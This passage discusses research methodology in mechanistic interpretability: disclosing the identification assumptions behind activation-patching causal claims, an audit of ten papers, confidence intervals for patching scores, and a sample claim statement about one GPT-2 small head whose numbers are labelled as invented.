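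Built-in circuits may also be tidier than learned ones. A compiled model usually gives each component one job and has no redundant ones. When designers train a circuit in, they also train the other components not to affect the answer. Both kinds of model may therefore lack the backups and erasers that joint removal reveals in ordinary language models, so error rates measured on them could make the methods look more independent than they are. Researchers could reduce this problem by building in a backup head or an eraser and measuring how much the overlap in errors grows, though this would cover only the complications they already know about.

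### Disclosing what a causal claim assumes

In May 2026, *Position* proposed that researchers disclose identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to support a causal claim. They would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list each assumption, with reasons to believe it. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails, or a description of a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions are false.

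The proposal borrows this norm from econometrics, where researchers routinely debate such assumptions. For activation patching, it lists three assumptions: that the chosen components include every causal route, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the output measure captures the behaviour. Some claims about a single head don't depend on the first assumption. For example, a head can lower the logit difference by 2 whether or not the researcher has found every other route.

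An audit of ten well-known papers supports the proposal:

| What the audit looked for | Yes | In part | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions, or some discussion of them | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used in place of an argument for the causal claim | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row covers papers that treat a good score, such as a circuit's recovery of the model's performance, as if it also justified the causal interpretation. The two papers that distinguished the score from the interpretation both studied how such scores fail.

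The audit shows that the omission occurs, but not how common it is. One person coded the ten papers, which were chosen deliberately rather than at random. Two people then coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated section, but this was almost guaranteed because those materials would rarely reveal one. They agreed only modestly about whether papers partly disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an argument, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements.

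Disclosure could become boilerplate, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. A list of assumptions that appears unchanged in every paper would help nobody. The requirement to name a result that would count against each assumption is harder to meet with stock phrases, because the result has to fit the particular experiment.

### A model statement for reporting an agreement

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a useful format for the numerical part of such a disclosure. Researchers reporting a score define it as an average over a named population of prompts and a named set of interventions, then give a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of an answer's logit difference that patching restores, 738 random prompts are enough for a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05, whatever the distribution of scores.

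That interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good needs a wider interval. Asiaee's simplest method would give about ±0.11 after 738 prompts, though a method that adapts to the variance of the scores can narrow this. Forcing scores into the range from 0 to 1 turns every negative score into zero, which hides components that work against the answer. No interval of this kind accounts for the chance that the prompts fail to isolate the behaviour.

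The following statement combines these recommendations for a claim about one head. The numbers are invented.

> We claim that head H in GPT-2 small causally supports the choice of the indirect object in sentences that mention two names and then repeat one. On 800 of these sentences with the correct name first, replacing H's output with its output on a sentence with two different names lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on average (95% interval 1.1 to 1.3). Attribution patching with the same prompts and baseline gives 1.1, which supports only the linear approximation. Direct logit attribution gives 1.3, which suggests that later layers respond little to H. All three scores use the same sentences, the same wrong answer and the whole head as the unit, and they would also agree if H favoured whichever name comes first. We therefore repeated the patching on 400 sentences with the correct name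 second, where a head that favours the first name would have a negative score. We wrote down this prediction before running the test, and the score was 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1). We did not remove H together with other heads, so we don't know whether they could replace it. We also did not transfer its activation to another kind of sentence, so we make no claim that it carries a reusable signal.
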